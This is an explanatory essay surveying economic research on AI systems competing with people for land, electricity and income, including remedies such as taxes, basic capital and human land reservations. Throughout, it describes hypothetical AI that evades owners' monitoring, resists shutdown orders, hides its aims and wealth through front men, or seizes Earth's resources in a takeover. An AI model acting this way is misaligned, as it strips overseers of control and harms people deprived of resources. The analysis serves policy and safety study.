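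3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

Taking property rights away from machines would meet the first condition only if it also stopped them from using the rent in practice. Korinek lists several ways machines could gain control of resources. Under property law, they could start with an endowment or build one up through higher productivity or greater patience. They could also extract rent by outwitting people, or take resources by force. He gives computer viruses as an example of machines that absorb resources outside the law. He also mentions *agency rents*, the income an agent keeps because the person it works for cannot fully monitor it. The machines in Ely and Szentes's model own nothing, but they still get rents because their owners monitor them imperfectly.

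The condition also looks stricter than necessary. Korinek presented the result in conference slides without a proof, and in the one-good example people can survive on much less than all the rent. They need 56% of the rent to remain at 1 unit when a machine does the work of four people, but only 2% when it does the work of 100, because the same land then supports an output of 99. If people kept even a small fixed share of the land, their numbers would grow as machines improved. They would die out only if machines kept gaining land, so a steady loss of ownership is more dangerous than machines owning a small share.

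The condition on fixed factors fails if even one of the things people need to live is valuable to machines. Korinek has in mind factors such as land and energy, which people need to grow food. An AI has no use for wheat, but it could use the field for solar panels. If a field would bring in \$5,000 a year as a solar farm and \$1,000 as a wheat farm (both figures are invented), people have to pay at least \$5,000 a year to keep growing wheat there. They could avoid this price if they had other fields that were useless for panels, or if machines found cheaper energy elsewhere. So the condition might hold for some goods and some places without holding for everything people need to live.

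Human labour meets the last condition today, since people build the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. But this dependence could protect only a few people. If machines could do everything except one kind of repair, and one person could do that repair for 10,000 machines, a million machines would need only 100 people. The machines would have an economic reason to keep those 100 well fed, but not to feed anyone else. Even that protection would end when a machine learned to do the repair. Lo and Zhao's result that AI lineages cannot eliminate people they depend on has a similar weakness.

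### Early gains and later losses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2019), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, examine how people would experience such a race and consider two ways it might begin.

In one scenario, the rich buy technology that improves their minds and bodies, and they have a strong incentive to keep buying because they compete with other rich people who do the same. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right while others ration it more by ability to pay. Life expectancy in the richest countries is already two-thirds longer than in the least developed ones. If intelligence also depended on money, enhanced people might become so much more productive than everyone else that they would in effect be a separate species. Competing with them would then put unenhanced people in the same position as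 competing with machines.

In the other scenario, AI systems develop separately from people, who do not or cannot assert ownership over them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect such systems to have the drives Omohundro described. They point out that owners have not always been more intelligent than what they own, and that people could still threaten to switch the computers off. But a large enough gap in intelligence might make ownership meaningless, just as a two-year-old could not enforce property rights against adults.

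AI systems are getting better at producing things and cheaper to reproduce, as computing power per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, while the amount of food needed to raise a person hardly changes. Suppose that a machine produces an eighth as much as a person for each unit of upkeep, and that this ratio doubles every two years. After eight years the ratio would reach 2, the level at which machines in the earlier example start to pay for themselves.

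Most people would be pleased at first. AI systems would put little pressure on prices, because many of the scarce things they wanted, such as silicon, would be of little interest to people. People would gain from trade and higher productivity, though those without useful skills would already be losing income. Anyone who had something valuable to AI systems, such as intellectual property or programming skills, would do especially well, at least until AI systems could supply it themselves.

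Later, the growing number of AI systems would compete for land and energy, pushing prices beyond what ordinary people could afford. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think people would necessarily starve. People might instead have too few children to replace themselves, because they could not afford the space and education they wanted for them. If every generation were 80% the size of the one before, the population would fall by almost 90% in ten generations without hunger or violence. This would be hard to distinguish from population decline with other causes.

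People start out owning the land, so higher prices would also make them richer. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to be tempted to sell because AI systems may be more patient and may earn more from the same resource. If a plot brings in \$1,000 a year, a person who discounts the future at 5% a year would value it at \$20,000, and an AI that discounts at 2% would value it at \$50,000. Both would gain from a sale at \$30,000. But if the seller spends the money, their grandchildren have neither the plot nor the \$30,000, while the AI still has the plot. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that people may have to give up the right to sell some of what they own, an arrangement they call a human "reservation". It would work only if the AI systems respected it.

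The argument depends on machines that serve their own needs or on owners who want ever more machines. If people received the rent and wanted only the goods that machines produce, they would stop adding machines once another one wouldn't pay for itself. Owner-directed AI can still leave landless people destitute, as the example showed, but it doesn't drive the human population towards zero unless the owners prefer machines to people.

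### How scarce electricity is now

Korinek thought in 2018 that a race between people and machines for scarce resources might already have begun. His evidence included rising programmers' wages and land prices in Silicon Valley, labour's declining share of income, and the growing savings of technology companies. The Darden School of Business reports that he regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples so far of artificial agents that absorb resources, and that technology companies spent \$20 billion on server farms in 2018. The IEA reports that by 2025 capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded \$400 billion, although that figure covers more than server farms.

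We can't tell from these figures whether AI systems use resources for their own ends or for their owners'. A company that buys land for a data centre bids up the price by the same amount whether its machines serve its shareholders or themselves. The figures are more useful for judging how much of the world's resources AI uses in total.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh | 950 to 1,000 TWh |
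| World electricity consumption | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 2.8% to 3.0% |

The world totals come from the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The 1,000 TWh projection is from the agency's World Energy Outlook for 2026, which attributes about 75% of the increase to facilities built for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees \$4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts world electricity generation in 2025 at 32,402 TWh. Data centres' share of that is 1.5%, which is lower than their share of consumption because generation includes power lost on the way to customers.

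Data centres account for only about 9% of the growth in world electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030. Factories, cooling and electric vehicles account for much of the rest. If as much as a tenth of data-centre electricity went to self-directed AI in 2030, that AI would use 0.3% of the world's supply. Worldwide, AI therefore does not yet use enough electricity to leave people without power.

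The shortages are local and arise because supply responds slowly. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support at their peak. The IEA does not expect companies to build all of them. It also reports that a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips may last at least until the end of 2027. These shortages limit AI as well as the people who compete with it for supplies.

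A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. The IEA explains that extra demand can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed cost of power stations and lines. Where supply is tight, the new demand may require expensive investment, which can raise bills.

Suppose a grid serves 100,000 households that each use 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Its fixed costs are \$40 million a year, or \$40 per MWh, and fuel costs \$60 per MWh, so each household pays \$1,000 a year. Then a data centre opens that uses as much electricity as all the households combined.

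| What the data centre requires | Cost per MWh for households | Household bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, because the grid has spare capacity | \$20 + \$60 | \$800 |
| New plants and lines costing \$80 million a year, which all users share | \$60 + \$60 | \$1,200 |
| The same plants and lines, which the data centre pays for | \$40 + \$60 | \$1,000 |

The machines use the same amount of electricity in all three cases, but the household's bill varies by \$400. As the IEA says, policymakers decide how to divide the costs. As long as a data centre pays its bills, a regulator can charge it for new lines whether its AI works for shareholders or for itself, but a system running on stolen power would escape the charge.

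Better technology has not reduced AI's total electricity use so far. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If every task had needed a tenth of the energy it did in 2024, the electricity used in 2025 would have been enough for 15 times as many tasks. Some of it went instead to more demanding work, such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

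### When cheap goods make land expensive

It might seem that if AI makes most things cheap, people will have more money to spend on land and will bid up its price. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this depends on how much more of the cheap things people buy. In the model, people buy an automated good that machines can produce in any quantity, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Total rent on the fixed good is

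$$p\bar S=\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(M-qX),$$

where $p$ is its price, $\bar S$ its quantity, $M$ the total resources available to spend or use in production, $q$ the price of the automated good and $X$ the quantity of it that people buy. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is how strongly people want the fixed good compared with everything else. So rent rises when people spend less on the automated good, and falls when they spend more.

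Suppose $M=100$, $\beta=\gamma$, and people buy 40 units of the automated good at a price of 1. Rent is then 60. Now suppose automation halves the price.

| Units people buy at the new price | Spending on the automated good | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as before | 20 | 80 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 120 | 60 | 40 |

When the price halves, rent rises as long as people buy less than twice as much as before, because they spend less on the automated good. If they bought 70 units, for example, they would spend 35, and rent would rise to 65. Song discloses that AI tools did much of the work on the paper, including derivations, and that people still have to make a final check of the proofs. This result is easy to check, however, because it follows from the assumption that people pay for the automated good and then divide the rest of their spending between the fixed good and everything else in a constant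 ratio.

The reassuring result in the table's last row does not apply to Korinek's race, because machines in Song's model do not use land. They turn general resources into goods, and only people want the fixed good. If data centres also need land and power, a boom in demand for their output makes both scarcer. The extreme case is a lineage that always wants more copies.

Who gets the fixed good depends on who owns what. If $\delta$ is the share of the remaining spending that goes to the fixed good, a household's share of that good is

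$$u_i=(1-\delta)\,\mu_i+\delta\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is its share of other purchasing power and $\epsilon_i$ is its share of the fixed good's ownership. With $\delta=1/2$, a household that has 1% of the purchasing power but owns no land gets only half a percent of the land's services. Equal land ownership doesn't always help, either. Suppose one of two households has 80% of the money and 20% of the land, while the other has the reverse. Each gets the use of half the land. If a reform then divides the land equally, the household with more money gets 65%.

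Song also distinguishes two ways in which compute can be scarce. If the number of chips and people's demand are both fixed, but better software gets more out of each chip, chips eventually earn almost no rent. If chips instead limit output to less than people want, their owners keep collecting rent however good the software becomes. Self-directed AI systems that always wanted to run more copies would keep chips scarce in the second way.

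### The Sun's energy and the Earth's share

Every fixed factor mentioned so far is fixed only for people who stay on the Earth. Korinek and Stiglitz consider the possibility that AI would lift one constraint after another, and put human energy use at about 0.1% of what the Earth receives from the Sun. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that people use 633 exajoules (EJ) a year and that about 5.5 million EJ of sunlight reach the Earth, which puts the share closer to 0.01%.

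Exponential growth uses up even this margin surprisingly fast. Energy demand that grows at a rate $r$ from $D_0$ reaches a limit $D_1$ after

$$t=\frac{\ln(D_1/D_0)}{r}$$

years. At 15% a year, total demand would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 60 years, and the Sun's entire output in about 200. Nachtrieb and Smith base the 15% on the recent growth of data centres. Applying it to all human energy use makes the limits look too close. Starting from the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, the same growth would take about 100 years to reach the first limit and 240 to reach the second. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves mention that rising energy prices and better efficiency could slow the growth long before then.

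Extra energy would not solve every problem on the ground, because all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Fusion power adds heat that would not otherwise be there. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, this heat would bring the surface to boiling point in about 67 years. People would be in trouble much sooner. By the same simple physics, 3°C of warming would take roughly 250 to 300 times today's energy use, all from sources other than sunlight. The Earth's capacity to lose heat is therefore another fixed factor, and machines can tolerate temperatures that people cannot.

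A very capable AI might leave the Earth and collect energy around the Sun instead. Yudkowsky argues that this would not protect the Earth's sunlight, even though only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would surround the Sun with collectors, and sunlight would reach the Earth only if the AI left a gap for it. The AI would lose very little energy by leaving the gap, but it would still need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a billionaire for money. The same fraction of \$170 billion is \$77, which the billionaire would hardly notice losing, but he doesn't give \$77 to everyone who points this out. People could buy the light only if they had something to sell that was worth more to the AI than the energy.

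The reply is that the \$77 would keep billions of people alive, and almost anyone who cared about them at all would pay that. If everything the AI could gain around the Sun is worth 1 to it, it needs to value people's survival at only 0.00000000045 to leave the gap. An AI that learned from human writing might well care that much, even if its makers had failed to align it in most other ways.

An AI that cares somewhat about people might still take the resources they need. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the agent valued each unit of energy left to people at 0.9 and took it anyway, because another use was worth 1. To spare the Earth, an AI would have to value people having enough, rather than value each unit of energy slightly less when people hold it. An AI with only a faint concern for people might also satisfy that concern with fewer resources, for example by keeping a few thousand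 of them in an enclosure.

Sunlight may be the smallest part of what an AI would lose by sparing people. If leaving them free created a one-in-a-million risk that they would build a rival AI and ruin everything, the AI's expected loss from that risk would be over 2,000 times its loss of sunlight. It could reduce the risk by disarming people instead of killing them, but then it would have to keep watching them.

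An AI that spared the Earth could also lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Suppose it would finish its collectors a year sooner if it took the Earth's materials first. If it values all years equally and expects to use the Sun for five billion years, waiting loses it one part in five billion of the total, which is less than it would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, the same wait loses it nearly 5% of everything it hopes to gain. An impatient AI would therefore need to care about people far more than a patient one to be willing to wait.

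An AI would also have to spread beyond the Earth before it could spare people without giving up much. While it was confined to the Earth, leaving half of the planet's sunlight for crops and forests would mean giving up half of the solar energy it could collect.

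## What solving alignment would and would not settle

When AI does most of a country's work, much of the income may go to outsiders. They could be foreign investors, or AI systems that keep what they earn. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that for inequality among the country's own people, these two cases are identical. Their equation for the population's total income is, in simpler notation,

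$$I=(1-t_W)\,W+(1-t_C)(1-z_C)\,C+(1-t_S)(1-z_S)\,S+T.$$

Here $W$ is people's income from work, $C$ is income from physical capital, including computers and robots, and $S$ is income from AI software. Each $t$ is a tax rate, and $T$ is the total the government pays out in equal amounts to everyone. Outsiders receive a share $z_C$ of the income from capital and a share $z_S$ of the income from software.

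Suppose capital earns 60, people earn 30 from work and software earns 10. (These numbers are invented.) If outsiders receive half the income from capital and all the income from software, and there are no taxes or payments, people have

$$30+0.5\times 60+0\times 10=60,$$

and the outsiders have the other 40. The result is the same whether the 40 goes to shareholders abroad or to AI systems that spend it on more servers.

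Inequality within a country can fall as outsiders take more. Suppose two households each earn a wage of 10, and one also has capital that earns 40, so their incomes are 50 and 10. If outsiders acquire nine-tenths of that capital without paying for it, the incomes become 14 and 10. The gap narrows because the richer household has lost most of its income. Growiec and colleagues expect something similar if people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side and the AI systems' share approaches 100%. A government that tracked only income inequality among its citizens could mistake this for progress.

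### Where the equivalence ends

The difference appears if a government taxes income from capital and software at 20% and divides the revenue equally among its people. If the outsiders pay, the tax raises 14, and people have 24 from capital, 30 from work and 14 from the government, or 68 in total. If the outsiders avoid the tax, it raises only 6, all of it from the people themselves, and their total income stays at 60.

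Revenue from this tax depends on whether the government can collect the money, since a law-abiding AI system might pay and a foreign investor might hide profits in a tax haven. But governments generally have more leverage over human owners than over AI systems. Owners need courts to enforce their claims, and a state can refuse to do so. Mexico, for example, took over the property of foreign oil companies in 1938. Domestic owners are also a small minority of voters. Human owners need breathable air and a tolerable climate, so they have reason to object before machines make the planet uninhabitable, although a very rich owner might be content to protect one estate.

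None of this restrains an AI system strong enough to ignore property rights. Growiec and colleagues write that such a system could set people's incomes at any level, potentially zero, and that redistributive policies would then be irrelevant. They assume in their survey of policies that people avoid this outcome. Any plan to share the income therefore requires somebody to keep control of AI systems first, but control alone does not share the income. In the example, AI systems perfectly aligned with foreign shareholders would still leave people with 60 out of 100 before tax.

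### When an owner orders the machine to look after itself

Some cases belong to both problems. An agent whose owner has ordered it to keep itself running, like some of the self-funding agents described earlier, uses resources for its own upkeep because it is obeying its owner. Alignment adds the owner's ability to change the order later, unless the original order was to keep running whatever the owner said afterwards.

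Owners may have commercial reasons to give such orders. The blogger Zvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the best way to achieve a goal will be to give it to a very capable AI and let the AI gather resources independently. Suppose two agents want the same electricity contract, and the seller accepts the first reasonable offer. An agent that has to wait a day for its owner's approval will lose to one that can sign immediately, even if the owner always approves. Owners therefore face the pressure Hendrycks describes to remove checks. In Zvi's scenario, the AI systems need not misunderstand their instructions, disobey them or revolt.

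If AI systems compete with people for resources on their owners' orders, aligning them better with their owners would not solve the problem, because the owners are already getting what they asked for. A legal limit on the orders owners may give could help. For example, the law could require every agent to accept a shutdown order from its owner, the owner's heirs or a court. That rule would work only on agents that obey the law, so it would still depend on alignment or on security measures.

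### Firms that never stop reinvesting

Competition between firms can have the same effect without anyone ordering a machine to preserve itself. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines an economy in which researchers have solved the technical side of alignment and governments interfere with markets as little as possible. A firm grows by reinvesting its *retained earnings*, the money it has left after paying everyone else. In simplified form, these are

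$$RE=F-wL-(i+\delta)K-g,$$

where $F$ is the value of output, $wL$ is wages, $iK$ is dividends and interest, $\delta K$ is the wear on machines and buildings, and $g$ is taxes.

Suppose a firm with capital of 200 produces 100. It pays 40 in wages, 15 to its investors and 15 in taxes, and spends 20 replacing worn-out equipment. It retains 10, so its capital grows by 5% a year. An otherwise identical rival that pays its investors nothing retains 25 and grows by 12.5%. If both keep growing at these rates, the rival will be about four times as large after 20 years. Pueyo expects selection for faster growth to reduce every payment that leaves the firm. Wages would fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper, and machines would also replace senior managers. Firms would eventually produce mainly for other firms' investment, which serves no human purpose.

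Owners also lose out in this scenario, but a firm that pays no dividends can still make its owners rich. Its shares rise in value, and the owners can sell them or vote for a dividend later. Pueyo's conclusion therefore holds only if firms have no effective owners or own one another. If two firms own each other, any dividend one pays goes to the other, and no household receives it. People would first have to give up their shares or sell them to the firms. Like the landowners who sell to more patient AI systems, those who sold would receive money once, and their grandchildren would have no claim.

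Pueyo also doubts that people could keep collecting profits from firms much more intelligent than they are. He compares such people to parasites, which usually survive on more complex organisms by breeding quickly. This comparison gives too little weight to the law. The courts that enforce a pensioner's right to dividends also enforce the firm's contracts, so the firm cannot easily do without them. This protection lasts only as long as the state is willing and able to provide it.

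Pueyo's remedy is *degrowth*, an economy that no longer aims at constant expansion. Customers and governments would favour firms with good scores on a public record of their social and environmental performance. Paying workers well and using fewer resources would then help a firm survive. A country that did this alone might lose business to countries that didn't, so Pueyo also wants democratic control over international markets.

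### Losing resources to AI that obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture. They call people *disempowered* when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. The economic and political part of the mechanism goes like this:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Consumer spending is around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.
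2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most jobs. Firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. Expecting this, people and firms invest less in training, which speeds up the change.
3. As wages shrink, firms earn less from selling to people and more from supplying one another. Governments get their revenue from AI profits and their security from machines, so they lose less by neglecting citizens.
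4. Firms use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace still more people.
5. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

AI systems that obey their operators could still outbid people for resources. A mining company's AI might buy electricity to produce metal for a robot manufacturer, whose AI sells robots back to the mine. Both systems follow their operators' instructions, but nearby households cannot match what the mine pays for electricity.

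Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may still be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second if something stays scarce. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI-run businesses that pay nothing to households own the rest. Both earn 10% a year. People spend half their returns, while the businesses reinvest everything. After a century, people's capital is about 130 times as large, but their share of all capital has fallen to 8%. They can buy far more of anything that machines can make in any quantity. But if each side spends on electricity in proportion to its capital, their share of the electricity has also fallen to 8%.

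Electricity supply would have to grow by about 2.5% a year for people to keep the amount they started with. The IEA's projection for 2025 to 2030 implies world growth of about 3.6% a year, so people would still gain if that pace continued for the whole century. They would lose if supply grew by less than about 2.5% a year, or if the AI-run businesses earned much higher returns than people did.

People could also lose goods that AI systems have no use for. Suppose it costs \$30 million a year to keep a region's food-distribution network open, and 100,000 households share the cost at \$300 each. If only 20,000 can still afford to buy from it, each has to pay \$1,500, and some of them will drop out too. The network may close even though nobody else wanted the food. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy geared to AI might stop maintaining such supply chains.

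A government could give people enough money to keep such networks open. However, Kulveit and colleagues point out that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, which would gain leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their work.

### Whether owners and voters would stop it

The economist Tyler Cowen is not convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he notes that people were already making cheap copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and asks why AI should not stay decentralised, with plenty of human owners. He also sees no reason to think AI systems would collude against people, especially across borders. He argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power if society unites against them, but that this rarely happens to anyone except extreme criminals.

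Zvi replies that the process is driven by competition, not collusion, so more competition between AI systems would make it worse. He adds that the checks and balances people have among themselves do not keep monkeys alive. He is right about collusion, but Cowen's point about ownership is harder to dismiss. If most people own part of the AI-run businesses and can make them pay dividends, they receive as profit the money they used to receive as wages. Zvi answers that owners will give up control to stay competitive, so the two disagree about whether legal ownership will continue to bring any income.

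David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out in an interview with Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. This is good evidence that owners can lose relative influence without anyone confiscating their property. It is weaker evidence that they end up unable to feed themselves, since aristocrats who kept their land still had something everyone needed.

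Owners and voters might also notice the problem and act. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people can study a gradual loss of influence as it develops and use AI to help them respond, whereas an AI takeover may be impossible to stop by the time it is apparent. The essay also argues that transferring decisions to AI does not always mean losing control. Human leaders can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give people more effective control over what happens.

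People can notice a problem and still have no reason to stop causing it. Suppose ten people each own a company, and each company can make \$3 million by buying more electricity. Each purchase raises the ten owners' own living costs by \$5 million in total, shared equally. An owner who buys gains \$3 million and bears only \$0.5 million in extra costs, so every owner buys. After all ten purchases, each owner has gained \$3 million but pays \$5 million more in living costs, a net loss of \$2 million. An AI aligned with any one of these owners would advise that owner to buy unless the others agreed to stop. All ten would gain from a binding agreement not to buy, which their AI systems could help to write and monitor.

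The dispute is partly about whether capable AI would make such agreements easier, since it could detect cheating sooner but could also help parties cheat. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices, and because countries that adopt limits may lose ground to those that don't.

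A single government has much more control over land and electricity than over AI services. It can decide who may build on its land or connect to its grid, and nobody can move the land abroad, whereas a company can run its software in another country. Land and electricity are also what people would miss most, so voters could protect much of what matters to them without a worldwide agreement, provided that their government still answers to them.

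### What each remedy can do

If wages collapse, people will need another source of income. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) name government benefits and widely distributed ownership of capital as two possibilities. They see a case for encouraging people to keep working if their jobs create social connections or political stability, or if people undervalue what work does for them. But they think society would do better in the long run to provide those things in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* adds that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate people who lose out, using taxes that do not discourage production to fund the payments.

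Land taxes are the usual example, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's estimate that natural resources bring in less than 5% of all income. A tax on land and other natural resources would therefore raise little at first. It would raise more if AI made those resources scarcer, which is when people would most need the money.

Growiec and colleagues favour spreading the income from physical capital. They argue that AI software can quickly spread to all available computers, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income approaches 100%. A tax on the use of AI models might help at first but would eventually raise almost nothing relative to the size of the economy. Under *universal basic capital*, everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital. These rights must not be tradable, or ownership will become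 concentrated again. *Universal basic income* is an equal cash payment to everyone, which a tax on capital could fund. The payment has to rise with income from capital, since a fixed payment that starts at 20% of average income would be only 2% of it after average income had grown tenfold.

A tax on consumption works only if people consume most of what the economy produces. Suppose output is 100 and people consume 80 of it. A 20% tax on their consumption raises 16. If AI systems later use 90 for their own expansion and people consume 10, the same tax raises 2. Growiec and colleagues report that a tax on capital would then be necessary.

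Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Economically, this resembles a capital tax that funds a basic income, but companies pay before they build, which makes evasion harder. The cap also limits how many machines can compete with people for land and power, whoever the machines serve.

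Limits on what AI systems may own are aimed at self-directed AI in particular. Kulveit and colleagues include such limits among their stopgaps, but Zvi doubts that governments could enforce them. An AI could hold cryptocurrency or pay a person to own things on its behalf. Reserving some resources for humans, as Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, may be easier to enforce because inspectors can see who is using a field or a power line. The rule would have to cover use as well as ownership, or a human owner could rent the field to a data centre.

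| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | What it could worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with owners | AI systems stop taking resources against their owners' wishes | People who own nothing; owners who order machines to preserve themselves; firms that expand because their rivals do | The power of owners over everyone else, including the power to stage a coup |
| Alignment with people at large | Both problems, if nearly all powerful systems have it | Disagreement about what people want; competition from systems that serve only their owners | People's ability to correct the systems, if designers misjudge what people want and the systems resist change |
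| Broad capital ownership | The loss of wages, by giving everyone a share of the profits | AI that ignores property rights; richer bidders for land and power | Voters' willingness to limit AI, since their income would depend on its growth |
| Taxes and basic income | Poverty among people without capital, as long as the government can collect | Profits in tax havens; AI systems beyond the government's reach | People's dependence on a state that no longer needs their work |
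| Limits on AI property | The open accumulation of wealth by law-abiding, self-directed AI | Inequality between people; AI that steals or uses human front men | An AI system's incentive to hide its aims and its money |
| Resources reserved for people | Shortages of land, food and power, whether the higher bidder is a rich owner or an AI | Inequality in everything else; AI strong enough to seize the reserve | Total output, because some resources would not go to their most productive use |
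| Legal rights for AI | Some of the reasons a moderately powerful, self-directed AI has to fight or hide | Inequality between people; AI strong enough to win a fight cheaply | Competition for land and power, as AI systems buy them lawfully |
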